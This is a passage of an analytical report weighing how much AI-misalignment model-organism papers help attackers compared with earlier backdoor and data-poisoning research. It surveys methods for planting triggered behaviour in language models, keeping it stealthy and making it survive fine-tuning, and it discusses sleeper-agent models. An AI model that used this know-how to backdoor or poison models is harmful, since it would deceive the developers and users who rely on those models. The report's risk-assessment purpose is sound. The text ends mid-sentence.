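# What misalignment model-organism papers tell attackers beyond earlier backdoor and data-poisoning research

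## What is being compared, and what counts as uplift to an attacker?

A machine-learning model can behave normally on nearly every input and misbehave on a few that someone chose in advance. Security researchers have published ways of building such models since 2017. They call the planted behaviour a backdoor, or trojan, and whatever switches it on (a word, pattern, topic or situation) the trigger. Since 2024, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have also published papers in which they train language models to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour under controlled conditions. Some of these models contain backdoors in the security researchers' sense.

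Attackers can read both sets of papers, and before 2024 they already had plenty to read about hiding behaviour in a language model. Whether an alignment paper describing a misbehaving model helped them therefore depends on what it added to that earlier work, and for which attackers.

### Backdoors and poisoning

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) sets out the basic design. A user wants a neural network for some task, and a trainer supplies it, either by training it for the user or by putting a finished model on a public repository. The user doesn't fully trust the trainer, so the user holds back some test images and accepts the network only if its accuracy on them reaches a threshold, a*.

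A malicious trainer has to meet two conditions. The backdoored network's accuracy on the user's test images must be at least a*. And for every input x that contains the trigger, the network must output l(x), an answer chosen by the attacker that differs from the one an honestly trained network would give. The user doesn't know about the trigger and has no test images that contain it, so the user can't tell from test accuracy whether the network meets the second condition.

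Gu and colleagues met both conditions through the training data. They copied ordinary images, added a small mark to the copies, gave them false labels and trained the network on the originals and copies together. The user chooses the network's architecture, so an attacker can't add a separate trigger detector, but training created one within the existing weights. In a network for traffic signs, the researchers found groups of neurons in a late layer that fired only when the mark was present.

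That traffic-sign network was their main demonstration. It sorted American signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and a version trained without a backdoor classified 90.0% of clean images correctly on average. Three backdoored versions, each with a different sticker as its trigger, scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on clean images, and they classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. The researchers also put a sticky note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. In the worst of the three networks, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a user might well have noticed by checking each class separately, but probably not by looking only at the average.

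The share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour is the attack success rate, and the score on ordinary inputs is the clean performance. To these Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, add persistence: how far the planted behaviour survives later training, defences or a change of task. (Gu and colleagues had already tried a version of this, retraining their network on Swedish signs.)

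The vocabulary is less settled than these definitions suggest. Fendley and colleagues complain that "poisoning" has several meanings, and they separate two. In data poisoning, the attacker changes part of the training data and the victim trains the model. In model poisoning, the attacker runs or alters the training and gives the victim a tampered model. The two are easy to confuse. Fendley and colleagues cite *BadNets* as an example of poisoning through data alone, but the trainer in *BadNets* could change anything about the training procedure, and Gu and colleagues adjusted it in some experiments to make the attack work.

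Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) draw the same line in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, by asking what the attacker controls. An attacker who plants text on a website that a developer later scrapes controls some of the training data, while one who uploads a finished model for others to download controls the model itself. Controlling the model gives an attacker much more power, so an experiment that succeeds with that control is weak evidence that controlling some of the training data would have been enough.

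### Safety training and model organisms

Pre-training a large language model on a huge body of internet text produces a base model, which has picked up many tendencies from that text, some of them unwelcome. Developers then use safety training to make the model helpful and harmless. In the usual sequence, as Vassilev and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune the base model on a small, carefully written set of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then ask people to compare answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and use its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. They can also add adversarial training, which means finding inputs that cause bad behaviour and training the model to behave well on them.

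This matters to an attacker because a language model often goes through more training after the attack. Poisoned web text enters at pre-training, before safety training, and a company that downloads a tampered model may fine-tune it before use. If the later training removes the planted behaviour, the attack has failed, however high its success rate was beforehand. The behaviour might survive because safety training corrects what a model does on the inputs that developers think to use, and a backdoor has no effect on inputs without the trigger. Experiments are needed to establish whether it does survive.

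Alignment researchers came to the same experiment for a different reason. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a research proposal that a team at Anthropic published in 2023, says the field had almost no strong empirical evidence about the failures it feared most. One such failure is a model that performs well in training so that it will be deployed, then pursues some other goal after deployment. A model that did this competently would also pass its tests, so researchers could not simply look for one, and the proposal was to build one instead. A model organism of misalignment is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in a particular way so that they can study it, much as biologists study a disease in mice.

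The proposal describes several uses for such models. Researchers can vary the training to see what makes the failure more likely. They can test whether a safety technique catches or removes the problem in a model known to have it. They can also show the results to laboratories and governments that are deciding how seriously to take the risk. If ordinary safety training removed the deceptive behaviour from every model organism, that negative result would also be useful, as evidence that such behaviour is unlikely to arise in practice.

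Two kinds of model organism matter most for the comparison with security research. The first is the sleeper agent, which behaves well until a trigger appears. Researchers build sleeper agents to test whether safety training removes the triggered behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes how Hubinger and colleagues installed deceptive behaviours in language models in 2024 and then measured their persistence. Security researchers would call this a persistence test on a backdoored model. The second is emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It needs no trigger, so in the older literature it most closely resembles data poisoning.

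Researchers have since come to use model organisms routinely in experiments. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses four kinds, including emergent misalignment, to test whether one family of training methods strengthens or weakens bad behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five that misbehave only when their instructions suggest that oversight is low. The misbehaviours are modest (one model stops long tasks early, another fails to mention a danger the user has described), and each model has a well-behaved version for comparison.

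How much any of this shows about misalignment depends on realism, which matters more to alignment researchers than to attackers. *Model Organisms of Misalignment* ranks demonstrations on a scale. At the bottom are "existence proofs", where researchers train the behaviour in directly and learn only that a model is capable of it. At the top are failures that appear even though the developers designed the training to prevent them. A sceptic about AI risk can fairly dismiss the existence proofs because the model does what its makers trained it to do. But an attacker also intends to train a model to misbehave, so the demonstrations that prove least about accidental misalignment may be the most directly relevant to deliberate attack.

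The proposal's section on objections to its own programme covers whether the models might do harm themselves, whether current models are too weak for the experiments to work, and whether artificially induced failures resemble natural ones. It does not cover the possibility that an outsider might read the papers and copy the method.

### Marginal uplift

For a given attacker, the marginal uplift of a paper is:

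**P(success with the earlier literature and the paper) − P(success with the earlier literature alone)**

If a paper reduces the resources an attack requires without making it more likely to succeed, the uplift is the resources saved. Whether uplift is measured by resources saved or by a higher chance of success, the baseline is the earlier literature. An alignment paper that describes a perfectly effective attack therefore provides no uplift to someone who could have carried out the same attack with the same resources using a 2019 security paper.

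P(success) is broader than the attack success rate that papers report, which is measured on a model that already contains the backdoor. A real attacker must also get the poisoned data or model to a victim and avoid detection, and the trigger must reach the model once it is in use. P(success) can therefore be close to zero for most of a paper's readers even when the paper reports an attack success rate of 99%.

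The uplift varies between attackers. Suppose a paper contains one piece of know-how that raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, an invented figure, for anyone who has it and can use it. Let q be the chance that an attacker would have had it anyway, and c the chance that an attacker who lacked it could use it after reading the paper. The uplift is (1 − q) × c × 30 percentage points.

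| Attacker (all figures invented) | q: would have had it anyway | c: could use it after reading | Success with earlier literature alone | Success with the paper as well | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 5% | 1% | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| Capable team | 25% | 80% | 20% | 38% | 18 points |
| State laboratory | 90% | 100% | 85% | 88% | 3 points |

The capable team gains most from a published idea, because it can apply the idea but can't count on discovering it. The novice also learns something new but can rarely use it, and the state laboratory could use the idea but would probably have worked it out for itself. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this middle range of capability the "Goldilocks zone".

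Which attackers gain from a publication depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, even very strong attackers gain, because they couldn't have made it themselves. If a finding comes as a finished tool that anyone can run, beginners gain too. Shevlane and Dafoe add that a single publication can contain several kinds of knowledge: the scientific insight matters most to strong attackers, the code to weaker ones, and the trained model to those who can't afford the training.

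In the same invented example, the novice's chance of success has multiplied by 2.5 and the capable team's by only 1.9, so comparing ratios would put the novice first, even though the novice still nearly always fails. The number of attackers also matters. If a thousand novices and only twenty capable teams tried, the paper would add about fifteen successes among the novices and between three and four among the teams. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly ask researchers to consider the whole population of wrongdoers, not just the most capable. The state laboratory's 3 points may hide a real saving if the paper spares it months of experiments, so the cost version of the definition is also needed.

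Nobody has measured these probabilities for model organism papers, and I doubt anyone could measure them very precisely. The formula is still useful for working out which facts would raise or lower the answer.

### What raises or lowers the uplift

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework supplies most of those facts. The quantity q in the example is what they call "counterfactual possession", meaning that the attacker would have had the knowledge even without the publication. They say the attacker might discover it independently, hear of it from other attackers, or read it in a paper that another group publishes soon afterwards. They would exclude that last route from a decision about whether to publish, along with the argument that a paper makes only an incremental contribution. But that route should still count when measuring what one paper changed.

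Evidence about q is scarce but does exist. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, mention a survey of experts, taken before the first paper on the phenomenon came out, which showed that they found the result highly unexpected. If specialists did not see it coming, most attackers probably had not either. (Whether knowing it does an attacker any good is another matter.)

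The quantity c corresponds to what Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption and application capacity, which they break down further:

- Receptiveness is whether attackers will read the research and understand it. It depends on them, and also on how much a paper discloses and where it appears.
- Sufficiency is how much of the attack the paper contains. At one extreme, it has everything an attacker needs. At the other, using it takes a large investment in equipment and in knowledge that the paper leaves out.
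- Transferability is whether knowledge meant for one side serves the other. The design of a detector can teach an attacker how to avoid detection.

I expect model organism papers to vary most in sufficiency. *How to train your model organism* reports a finding from earlier in 2026 that interpretability results from model organisms depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. Whether persistence is equally sensitive to the recipe remains to be shown. If it is, a paper that states the result but withholds the recipe tells attackers much less than one that publishes both.

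*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step procedure for assessing how much risk an open model adds beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. Open models here are large models whose weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, anyone can download. The six steps can also be applied to a paper if the earlier literature replaces existing technology as the point of comparison.

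1. **Threat identification.** Say what the misuse is, how somebody would carry it out, and who that is and with what resources. For planted behaviour this includes whether the attacker controls some data or the entire training run.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this misuse there would be without the release. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, and the cases they describe are Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, and an incident at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. None of these was a triggered backdoor in a language model.
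3. **Existing defences.** List what already stands in the way, such as filtering of training data, inspection of models and safety training itself.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what the release adds to the risk once those defences are in place. A model that recites biology already on Wikipedia adds little, and neither does a paper that repeats a known attack.
5. **Ease of defending against the new risk.** Ask how defences could adapt, since the release may help the people who build them.
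6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, for example the attacker's skill or the direction in which models are developing.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven published analyses of misuse, they found six incomplete. They said the six were not necessarily wrong but could not by themselves establish an added risk. In their own preliminary assessments, they found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities but considerably to the risk from sexual images made without a person's consent.

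The steps fit papers less well than they fit weights. A downloaded image model is a working tool, but someone who downloads a model organism still needs a use for the misbehaviour the researchers chose and a victim willing to run the model. Step 4 therefore has to cover mainly the knowledge in a paper, with any released model or code assessed separately.

### Technique, evidence and attention

A paper can help an attacker in three largely unrelated ways, so this report distinguishes them rather than treating them all as knowledge. A paper can supply a technique for doing something the attacker couldn't do before. It can supply evidence that a technique works against a given defence. Or it can draw attention to an option the attacker hadn't considered or taken seriously.

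*BadNets* did all of this. Corrupting training data was not new in 2017, and Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that did it to spam filters and intrusion detectors. Their technique used false training examples to plant a backdoor in a deep network that otherwise stayed accurate, and Vassilev and colleagues credit it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Their evidence concerned one defence, testing accuracy on held-out images. In their single-target experiments with handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honestly trained network. They also surveyed how people obtained pre-trained models and drew attention to the opportunities the usual routes gave an attacker to substitute a malicious one.

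Technique fits the formula most simply, since it raises the chance of success for attackers who can follow the method and didn't already have it. Evidence helps less directly. If an attacker already knows how to plant a backdoor, learning that it survives safety training tells them that the effort is worth making and which attempts to abandon, but gives them no new ability. This can be hard to find out alone, because an outsider who poisons web text can't run a large developer's safety training to see what survives it. A researcher inside such a company can run something close to it and publish the result. So even a capable team that knows the technique well might be unlikely to get the evidence without the publication. The evidence is also narrow, since a result against one defence, with one model size and one recipe, supports only a guess about others.

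Attention to an attack affects whether anyone tries it, which a calculation that assumes an attacker is already at work leaves out. Including it means multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance of success, with and without the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss attention from the defenders' side, as "sounding the alarm". They argue that an alarm is redundant when a technology has only one obvious misuse, but valuable when there are many hidden weaknesses and the publication singles one out. The same reasoning applies to attackers. A paper may change what they try if it identifies an unfamiliar weakness, but probably won't if it dramatises one they all knew about.

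## What could an attacker already read before 2024?

By the end of 2023, researchers had published work on most of the decisions in planting a behaviour in a language model: what triggers it, what the model then does, how much training data must change, and how to avoid detection. Fendley and colleagues surveyed this work. They searched for papers from 2018 onwards that mentioned poisoning or backdoors together with language models and training, screened the results by hand and kept 65. They excluded jailbreaks and other attacks that work through the prompt alone.

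The review by Fendley and colleagues came out in 2025, so it also covers papers that weren't public before 2024. By the dates in its bibliography, 34 of the 65 papers appeared between 2020 and 2023, 30 appeared in 2024, and one is undated. Some of the 30 were public earlier, because researchers often post a paper online before a conference publishes it. Fendley and colleagues date five of them to 2023 in their discussion, and a sixth was online by May of that year. At least 40 of the papers were therefore public before 2024.

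### Triggers: from odd words to ordinary topics

Fendley and colleagues describe an attack by its trigger and the behaviour it produces, either of which can be concrete or conceptual. A concrete trigger is a fixed change to the text, such as inserting a particular word. A conceptual trigger is a property that many texts can share, such as an old-fashioned style. A concrete behaviour might be giving one chosen label to every triggered input, and a conceptual one might be sounding hostile.

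An attack success rate means different things for concrete and conceptual behaviours. A concrete behaviour either appears or doesn't, so researchers can count how often it appears. For a conceptual behaviour, they need a function φ to score each output from 0 to 1 on, say, how insulting it is, and they report the average score. Percentages from the two kinds of experiment are hard to compare, since a model that slants 40% of its answers may be slanting about as many as the questions allow.

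Some of the earliest attacks on language models, around 2020, used rare words as triggers. Readers notice a stray nonsense word at once, and software can find it too. ONION, a defence from 2021, looks for words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent. Researchers soon developed triggers that contained no odd words. In *Hidden Killer* (2021), Qi, Li and colleagues paraphrased ordinary sentences into an unusual grammatical pattern, which served as the trigger. Others used writing style or particular synonyms. According to Fendley and colleagues, nearly all the attacks tested against ONION remained effective.

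The progression was uneven. Chan and colleagues were already using concepts in 2020. They trained a network to blend a chosen ethnicity or occupation into short reviews, and taught a classifier to associate that concept with a label they chose. Of the 65 papers, 27 involve concepts in some way.

A conceptual trigger can also be something that people write about anyway. Fendley and colleagues call this an identity trigger, because the attacker makes no change to the input when the model is in use. The attacker then has no need to get a trigger to the deployed model, because ordinary users will raise the topic themselves. (The two papers that the review describes as using dates as triggers are both from 2024.)

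### Planted behaviour: from wrong labels to slanted text

The first attacks on text models mostly targeted classifiers, so the planted behaviour was a wrong label, such as a hostile review marked as friendly or hate speech marked as harmless. Attackers could plant a wider range of behaviours in models that write text.

Fendley and colleagues report that in *Spinning Language Models* (2022), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained summarisation and translation models to lean towards chosen opinions or propaganda, which they called adversarial "spin". They defined the spin with a second task that scored text for a property such as toxicity or a particular sentiment, and trained the models to produce text that scored highly when the trigger was present. They used a standard measure of summary quality to check that the models still did their ordinary job.

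In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues poisoned code-completion models, which suggest code while a programmer types, to make them suggest insecure code. A programmer who accepts the suggestion puts the flaw into working software, where it can do damage long after the model suggested it. Later researchers looked for less conspicuous methods. In 2023, Aghakhani and colleagues put their insecure examples in the explanatory text inside code files, which shows that the poisoned part of a file doesn't need to be code that runs.

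### Poisoning instruction tuning

Developers turn a base model into a general assistant partly through instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning it on many tasks phrased as instructions. They often take the examples from crowdworkers, public datasets or their own users, which gives outsiders a chance to add malicious ones. The tuned model also applies what it learns on some tasks to others. In 2023 researchers tested whether behaviour planted by an attacker transfers in the same way.

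*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) assumed an attacker who could slip a few dozen to a few hundred examples into a much larger training set but had no access to the victim's model. It tested the attack on versions of T5, an open model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters.

In their first experiment, the researchers poisoned part of the training data with examples containing a chosen name, so that models would treat the name as a sign that a text was positive. They then inserted the name into negative texts, such as bad reviews, insults and threats, and had the models classify them in thirteen tasks not seen in training. The two larger models misclassified nearly all of these texts but were no less accurate on ordinary ones. A moderation tool built on such a model would let a threat through if it mentioned the name. The attack worked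 even when the trigger phrase was itself an insult, so a small number of examples could override what the models had learned about those words in pre-training.

The second experiment was meant to spoil the model's work on any task. When the trigger phrase appeared, the poisoned model's answers averaged two characters in length, compared with about 27 for an unpoisoned model. Across held-out tasks, the more effective of two methods lowered scores by 39.3 points on average, whereas inserting the phrase lowered an unpoisoned model's scores by about 8. Without the phrase, the poisoned model did slightly better than the unpoisoned one (47.4 against 46.2). This would make a poor covert attack because users would soon notice such short answers, but it shows that a planted behaviour can spread widely to tasks the attacker did not poison.

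Wan and colleagues also wrote that the main practical obstacle was getting an attacker's examples into the training set. OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models on a small fraction of the queries that users submitted, so those examples would probably have been left out.

In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) moved the trigger from the text to the instruction. An instruction-tuning example for a classification task consists of an instruction, a text and the correct label. The researchers rewrote only the instruction, in a small share of examples that already had the label they wanted. The model learned to give that label whenever the prompt contained the rewritten instruction.

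The comparison with older kinds of trigger used four classification datasets, covering film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets and types of question. Every attack had to keep the labels correct.

| Location of the trigger | Kind of trigger | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Rare words | 17.1% |
| Text | Writing style | 17.3% |
| Text | A fixed sentence | 21.2% |
| Text | Sentence structure | 45.9% |
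| Text | Words chosen for their link to the target label | 46.0% |
| Instruction | An instruction unrelated to the task | 80.4% |
| Instruction | Original instruction with altered sentence structure | 85.8% |
| Instruction | Original instruction in another style | 88.1% |
| Instruction | A new, plausible instruction for the task | 95.4% |

The most effective method kept accuracy on clean inputs within one percentage point of an unpoisoned model's on every dataset. Even an irrelevant instruction reached an 80% attack success rate, so an instruction's wording seems to matter less than its position. Xu and colleagues suspect that instruction-tuned models give more weight to instructions than to the texts that follow. The older triggers were at some disadvantage, since poisoning generally works less well when every label has to be correct.

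The planted response also appeared on 15 datasets from other kinds of task that the researchers had not poisoned, sometimes where the label made no sense as an answer. Xu and colleagues also used the method to make models decline to answer, and to make the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, produce strings the attacker had chosen in 93% to 96% of cases. Readers may have seen the Llama 2 results later than the paper's date suggests, since the first version went online in May 2023 and Meta released Llama 2 in July, so those results belong to a revision.

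Xu and colleagues poisoned the largest Llama 2 in two forms, the base model and the chat model that had already been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The attack succeeded less often on the chat model than on the base model (76.3% against 96.5% for film reviews, and 45.6% against 83.3% for hate speech). Because the poisoning came after the safety training, the experiment measured how hard it is to plant a behaviour in a safety-trained model. Fendley and colleagues take the result as a sign that such training greatly weakens the attack, but the experiment did not test whether safety training removes a behaviour that is already there.

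Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, combined a topic trigger with open-ended answers. Their attacker chooses a set of instructions X<sub>t</sub>, for example all those that discuss a certain politician, and a hidden instruction p, for example to describe that politician negatively. The poisoned model M should then behave like this:

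**M(x) = the response to x with p added, if x is in X<sub>t</sub>; the ordinary response to x, otherwise**

The model has learned, only from poisoned examples in its instruction-tuning data, to answer as though the user had typed p, even though nobody types it when the model is in use. Strictly speaking, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, this is a targeted poisoning attack and differs from most backdoors because the trigger is part of what the user means to ask.

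Yan and colleagues tested their attack on Alpaca, an open assistant trained on 52,000 examples. Poisoning 52 of those examples raised the share of negative answers about a US politician from 0% to 40%, and poisoning 520 raised it to 44.5%. Similar attacks raised the share from 6% to 72% for an AI company and from 10% to 32% for abortion. They suggest that abortion was the hardest target because the model had already been trained on so much text about it.

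The poisoned model was negative about the politician in 44.5% of its answers. That is low by the standards of classification attacks, but the stronger OpenAI model that had written Alpaca's training answers was negative in only 44.0% when the researchers gave it the hidden instruction openly. Some of the test questions asked for plain facts, which left little to slant. On unrelated instructions, the poisoned model's quality score was 5.0 out of 10, against 5.1 for the original. Its score for answers about the politician fell from 7.3 to 5.3, and the OpenAI model's fell by about the same amount.

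The same method worked less well for code. Yan and colleagues tried to make the model insert a harmless line into Python programs, as a stand-in for malicious code, and it did so in 39.6% of cases. The stronger model inserted the line in 95.7% of cases when told to. Only 3% of answers to Java questions contained the line, so the behaviour was mostly limited to Python, as intended.

### How much data, and does model size matter?

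Researchers usually report the amount of poison as a rate, the share of training examples that are poisoned. Fendley and colleagues find that attack success rises with this rate and then levels off. The lowest rate they single out comes from Zeng and colleagues, who in 2023 reached 90% success on a classifier by poisoning 0.145% of its data, but needed about ten times as much when the poisoned examples had correct labels. Yan and colleagues saw an effect at an even lower rate, turning 26% of answers about the politician negative with 26 examples (0.05%).

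The human feedback used in safety training seemed more resistant to poisoning. Also in 2023, Rando and Tramèr relabelled harmful answers as harmless in that feedback, and had to poison at least 5% of it before the attack worked. They thought this might be impractical.

All these rates come from fairly small datasets. A rate of 0.1% meant 52 examples for Alpaca but would mean an enormous number of documents in a pre-training corpus. In 2025 researchers reported that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow, so the rates had been misleading about how much data an attacker must poison.

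Evidence on model size was mixed in 2023. Wan and colleagues warn in their abstract that larger language models are increasingly vulnerable, and their first experiment supports this. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model misclassified more than twice as many texts as the 770-million-parameter one. In their second experiment, however, the trigger phrase lowered the smallest model's performance by 36.9 points on average and the 11-billion-parameter model's by only 25.0. Xu and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable in some cases. Yan and colleagues found that increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters made little difference to slanted answers but weakened the code attack.

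Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) examined the question more thoroughly in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They pointed out that Wan and colleagues had tested only three models, none above 11 billion parameters, and had done no statistical analysis. Their study used 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and three poisoned datasets. The first dataset contained helpful answers to harmful requests, and the second contained commentary hostile to a politician. The third trained in a backdoor that made the model write vulnerable code when a trigger was present.

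Bowen and colleagues scored each model's bad behaviour from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and estimated how the increase depended on the logarithm of the number of parameters. The coefficients were 0.063 for harmful answers, 0.040 for political slant and 0.024 for the backdoor. If the logarithm is natural, the increase would be about 0.15, 0.09 and 0.06 larger, respectively, in a model with ten times as many parameters. Only the backdoor coefficient was not statistically significant (p = 0.129). The backdoor was also the only behaviour with a trigger, so the evidence that larger models pick up more of the bad behaviour is weakest for the attack most like a sleeper agent.

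Google's Gemma-2 family was an exception, with larger versions apparently learning less from the poison. The researchers estimated a 96% probability that this reversal is real for harmful answers and above 99.9% for political slant, but only 64% for the backdoor. They could not tell whether the larger Gemma-2 models are unusually robust or the smaller ones unusually weak, though the smallest was more vulnerable than other models of its size. Without Gemma-2, the link between size and vulnerability was significant for all three datasets by the end of fine-tuning.

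Larger models therefore tend to be easier to poison, as Wan and colleagues warned, but there are exceptions. An attacker in 2023 could reasonably have concluded that a model's size would not protect it, but not that any particular larger model would be easier to poison. Of the commercial GPT models that Bowen and colleagues later tested, only GPT-4o mini learned the backdoor, and it did so moderately, at the highest poisoning rate.

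### Avoiding notice

Fendley and colleagues complain that researchers use "stealth" to mean several things. It can mean that the attacker changes very little data, that the poisoned examples have correct labels, that they read naturally, or that the trained model shows no telltale pattern in its internal activity. An attack can be stealthy in one of these senses but not another. For example, an attack that makes many different inputs produce the same output is easy to spot in the model, even if every poisoned example looks harmless.

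Poisoned examples with correct labels are harder for human checkers to spot than, say, a hostile review with a glowing rating, but they make the attack weaker. When Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples, the model misclassified 92.8% of the test texts if the labels were wrong and 55.6% if they were right. Using 400 correctly labelled examples raised the latter figure to 77.6%, so an attacker could recover some of the lost effect by adding more examples.

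Fairly simple filtering caught much of the poison. Wan and colleagues removed the 6.3% of training examples that their model predicted least well, which eliminated half of the poisoned examples. After retraining, misclassification fell to 35.2%, but ordinary accuracy also fell by 3%. A developer would have to accept that loss without knowing whether there had been an attack. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of each training example and discarded the poor ones. In four of seven attacks, this reduced the planted behaviour to about the level of an unpoisoned model. Asking the poisoned model to avoid bias had almost no effect on its slant. The researchers themselves found the bias in the slanted answers hard to identify without looking things up.

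The 2023 papers gave attackers methods that would get past an ordinary accuracy test and perhaps a quick reading of the data, but attackers could be much less sure of getting past a developer who screened the data.

### Weakening safety without a trigger

Anyone who can fine-tune a finished chat model can weaken its safety, a cruder attack than planting a backdoor. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could do this, and that even benign examples could. Bowen and colleagues cite the work as evidence that fine-tuning can remove the protections developers build in.

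This needs no trigger and isn't hidden, since it changes the model's answers to harmful requests in general. It mainly suits people who want those answers for themselves. The result for benign data was more surprising because it showed that fine-tuning could change behaviour unrelated to the examples, as emergent misalignment later showed more dramatically.

The table sets out what an attacker could have read by December 2023, leaving aside whether the planted behaviour survives further training.

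| Category | Public by December 2023 | Limits of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rare words, sentence structure, style and synonyms; rewritten instructions (Xu and colleagues); topics that users raise themselves (Yan and colleagues) | The review's two examples of date triggers came in 2024 |
| Planted behaviour | Wrong labels; slanted summaries and translations (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov); insecure code suggestions (Schuster and colleagues); failure on tasks the attacker never touched (Wan and colleagues); slanted answers to open questions (Yan and colleagues) | In the chat-model experiment on code, the inserted line was harmless and appeared in under half of answers |
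| Amount of data | About 50 to 100 examples in instruction tuning; at least 5% of human feedback data (Rando and Tramèr) | Small fine-tuning datasets; mixed results on model size |
| Stealth | Unchanged performance on ordinary inputs; natural wording; correct labels | Correct labels made attacks weaker, and filtering removed much of the poison |
| Loss of safety without a trigger | A few harmful examples, or even benign ones, in fine-tuning (Qi, Zeng and colleagues) | Requires the ability to fine-tune the model; nothing is hidden |

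## Was it already known that backdoors survive further training?

Gu and colleagues tested in 2017 whether a backdoor survives retraining. By the end of 2023, researchers had published many cases in which backdoors survived and some in which they didn't. Most of this work was on image networks and text classifiers, and the later training was usually fine-tuning for an ordinary task. It was therefore still quite uncertain whether a backdoor in a chat assistant would survive safety training.

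### Three kinds of persistence

Fendley and colleagues define persistence as an attack success rate that the researcher measures again after the victim has done something to the model. If M is the poisoned model and δ is whatever the victim does:

**persistence of M under δ = attack success rate of δ(M)**

A persistence figure therefore means little without a description of δ. The review sorts the possibilities into three kinds:

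- **Against defences.** The behaviour still appears when the victim uses a method designed to detect or disable backdoors. Of the 65 papers, 35 bear on this.
- **Against more training.** The behaviour still appears after the victim trains the model on new and presumably clean data (23 papers).
- **Across tasks.** The behaviour appears when the victim uses the model for a job other than the one the attacker had in mind (20 papers).

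A backdoor's ability to evade a defence is weak evidence that it would survive further training, because many defences never alter the model. ONION deletes suspicious words from the input, while RAP and STRIP flag inputs whose output changes unusually little when extra words are added. A backdoor could get past all three and still disappear in the next round of fine-tuning. Transfer across tasks is also weak evidence. Wan and colleagues and Xu and colleagues saw planted behaviour spread to tasks they hadn't poisoned, but in those tests they didn't train the model again after poisoning it.

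When a victim downloads a backdoored model and fine-tunes it for a new task, the backdoor must survive both the further training and the change of task. Fendley and colleagues call an attack "task aware" if the attacker knows what the new task will be and "task blind" if not. Knowing the task should make it easier to design a backdoor that survives.

One reason to expect a backdoor to survive further training is that the victim's data doesn't contain the trigger. But the training could still erase the backdoor, because a neural network uses the same weights for many purposes, and training it on one thing can accidentally overwrite another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

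### From American road signs to Swedish ones

Gu and colleagues imagined a user who downloads their backdoored network for recognizing American traffic signs and retrains it on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which detect visual features, and trains the last three layers from scratch, a common way to adapt an image network at the time.

| Swedish network built from | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
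|---|---|---|
| An honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| The backdoored American network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with 2.5 points for the network without a backdoor. The backdoored network did slightly better on clean images, so the user would have had no reason to suspect it. But retraining had removed most of the backdoor's effect. An American network trained to mislabel triggered signs at random got only 1.3% of them right, whereas the Swedish network still got a clear majority right.

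They then amplified the neurons that detect the trigger before handing the network over. In one version, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The 25% average drop claimed in the abstract seems to come from this strengthened version, since 45.1% is 25 points below the backdoor-free network's score on the same images.

This was a fairly gentle test of persistence, because the user's retraining didn't change the last convolutional layer, which contains the neurons that detect the trigger. The researchers confirmed that these neurons still fired after retraining. The surviving backdoor also only reduced the model's accuracy and didn't make it give an answer the attacker had chosen.

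### Text classifiers after the victim's fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig tested a harder case in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). The attacker publishes a tampered copy of BERT, a Google language model that people commonly downloaded and adapted, and the victim fine-tunes all of its weights on clean data. The planted behaviour therefore has to survive training that the attacker doesn't control.

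Their analysis shows what decides the outcome. Let L<sub>P</sub> be a score that is high when the model fails to show the planted behaviour, and L<sub>FT</sub> a score that is high when it does the victim's task badly. The gradient of each score is the direction in which changing the weights raises it fastest. Fine-tuning moves the weights a small step, of size η, against the gradient of L<sub>FT</sub>, and the resulting change in L<sub>P</sub> is approximately:

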